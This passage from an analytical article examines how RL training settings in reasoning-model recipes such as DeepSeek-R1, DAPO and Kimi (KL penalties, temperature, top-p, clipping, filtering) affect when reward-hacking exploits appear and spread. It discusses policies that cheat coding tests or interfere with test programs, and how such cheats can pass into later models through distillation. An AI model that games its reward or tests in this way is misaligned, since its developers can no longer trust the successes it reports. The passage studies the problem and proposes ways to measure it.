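The new version first multiplies the estimate by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. This factor equals 1 at the first update, but it has a gradient of its own, which adds (r − 1 − log r) · ∇log π. The terms in r cancel, leaving

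−log r · ∇log π.

Averaged over samples, this is the gradient of the usual per-token divergence, KL(π‖π_ref). In the earlier example, where a token's probability rose from one in a million to one half, the correction increases the penalty's weight from about β to 13.1β. The squared log ratio in Kimi's recipe has the same gradient when the samples come from the current policy.

DeepSeek made the change to stabilize training. If a token's probability had fallen from one half to one in 10,000, the old estimate would push it back up with a weight of about 5,000β when it was sampled, compared with 8.5β under the corrected estimate. Any protection against exploits is a side effect, and it would be slight with β near 0.001.

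### Settings that affect discovery more directly

A KL penalty hardly affects an exploit's first appearance, but several other settings in these recipes do. Developers chose those settings for stability, coherence or speed. The effects described below are inferences from how the settings work.

Temperature controls how often a model samples unlikely tokens. DeepSeek lowered it from 1 to 0.7 for the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, because higher values made the text incoherent. If one token is almost certain and an alternative has a probability of one in a million at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.7 makes the alternative about 370 times less likely.

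*Top-p sampling* excludes the least likely tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* recommends it during training so that the policy doesn't learn from extremely improbable tokens. The policy cannot discover an exploit that begins with such a token until training has made the token more likely. It can still discover a rare exploit if each token is likely enough to be kept. For example, five tokens with a probability of 1 in 10 each could all be kept, although the sequence has a probability of only 1 in 100,000.

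Clipping, which limits each update in PPO and GRPO, affects how fast a discovered exploit can spread. With the usual setting of 0.2, training stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20 percent since the policy generated the current batch of rollouts. *DAPO* found that this limit held back unlikely tokens and reduced exploration, so it raised the limit to 28 percent. The first stage of *DeepSeek-R1* used a setting of 10, which allows a token's probability to rise to 11 times its earlier value. If these were strict caps, a token's probability would need at least 72 batches to rise from one in a million to one half under the usual setting, 54 under *DAPO* and 6 under *DeepSeek-R1*.

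*DAPO* also discards every question on which all 16 responses succeed or all fail, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. If only a quarter of questions give mixed results, filling a batch of 512 takes about 2,048 questions and 32,768 rollouts. That is four times as many as without the filter, so each training step has four times as many chances to produce an exploit. The filter also keeps a question on which the only success is a cheat, while dropping similar questions with no success.

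### New behavior late in a large run

R1-Zero's training provides a rare record of when a new behavior appeared in a large run, though the behavior was not an exploit. DeepSeek counted how often the model wrote "wait" while checking its own reasoning, over a run of about 5.3 million rollouts at 512 per step. The word was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000, about 4.1 million rollouts into the run.

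A developer who inspected only the first third of the run would have missed this habit. But DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and says this caused a jump in response length and performance. Some of the late rise may therefore come from the new limit rather than gradual divergence.

An exploit discovered this late could reach later models. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each reasoning prompt from a checkpoint of R1's first reinforcement learning stage and kept only those it judged correct, about 600,000 in total. It then used them to fine-tune the next stage's model and several smaller models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a similar method, in which the final model is trained on the output of separate specialist models. Khalifa and colleagues showed that successful cheats can survive a filter for correctness. An exploit that took one policy millions of rollouts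 to find could then be fairly common in the next policy's reference model. DeepSeek does not report that this happened.

### What developers leave out

*DAPO* stated in March 2025 that OpenAI and DeepSeek had concealed important details of how they trained their reasoning models. Its team's first attempt with standard GRPO scored 30 on the math competition, against DeepSeek's 47 from the same base model. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek revealed its training cost for the first time in an updated version of its January preprint, published that September.

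For closed models, outsiders generally don't know whether a penalty was active, what its coefficient was, or which model served as the reference. Even if a published formula includes a penalty, its coefficient may have been set to zero, as in *DeepTool*. The more open reports also seldom give the policy's divergence in nats when a problem appeared.

Developers also disclose reward hacking selectively. DeepSeek describes hacking of its helpfulness reward model but says much less about whether policies exploited its coding tests. It built those tests partly by checking that they caught known incorrect submissions, but tests that pass this check may still miss code that interferes with the testing program. Developers may fix an exploit without publishing it, or never notice it.

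System cards and incident reports often describe finished models that cheat or break rules during evaluations. Such a model may have learned the behavior in reinforcement learning, picked it up from pretraining data, or worked it out during the evaluation. These cases are evidence about training only when the developer has traced the behavior to training.

Developers could fill part of this gap without repeating a large run. If they have kept the starting checkpoint, they can give it the prompts on which the exploit first appeared and count how often it produces the same exploit. For an exploit with several steps, they can also start the checkpoint just before each step of the successful rollout. If it often cheats from the halfway point but almost never gets there by itself, that would suggest that training made the exploit findable by changing the model's behavior in the earlier steps.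 Measuring the effect of a penalty would still require a second run without one.
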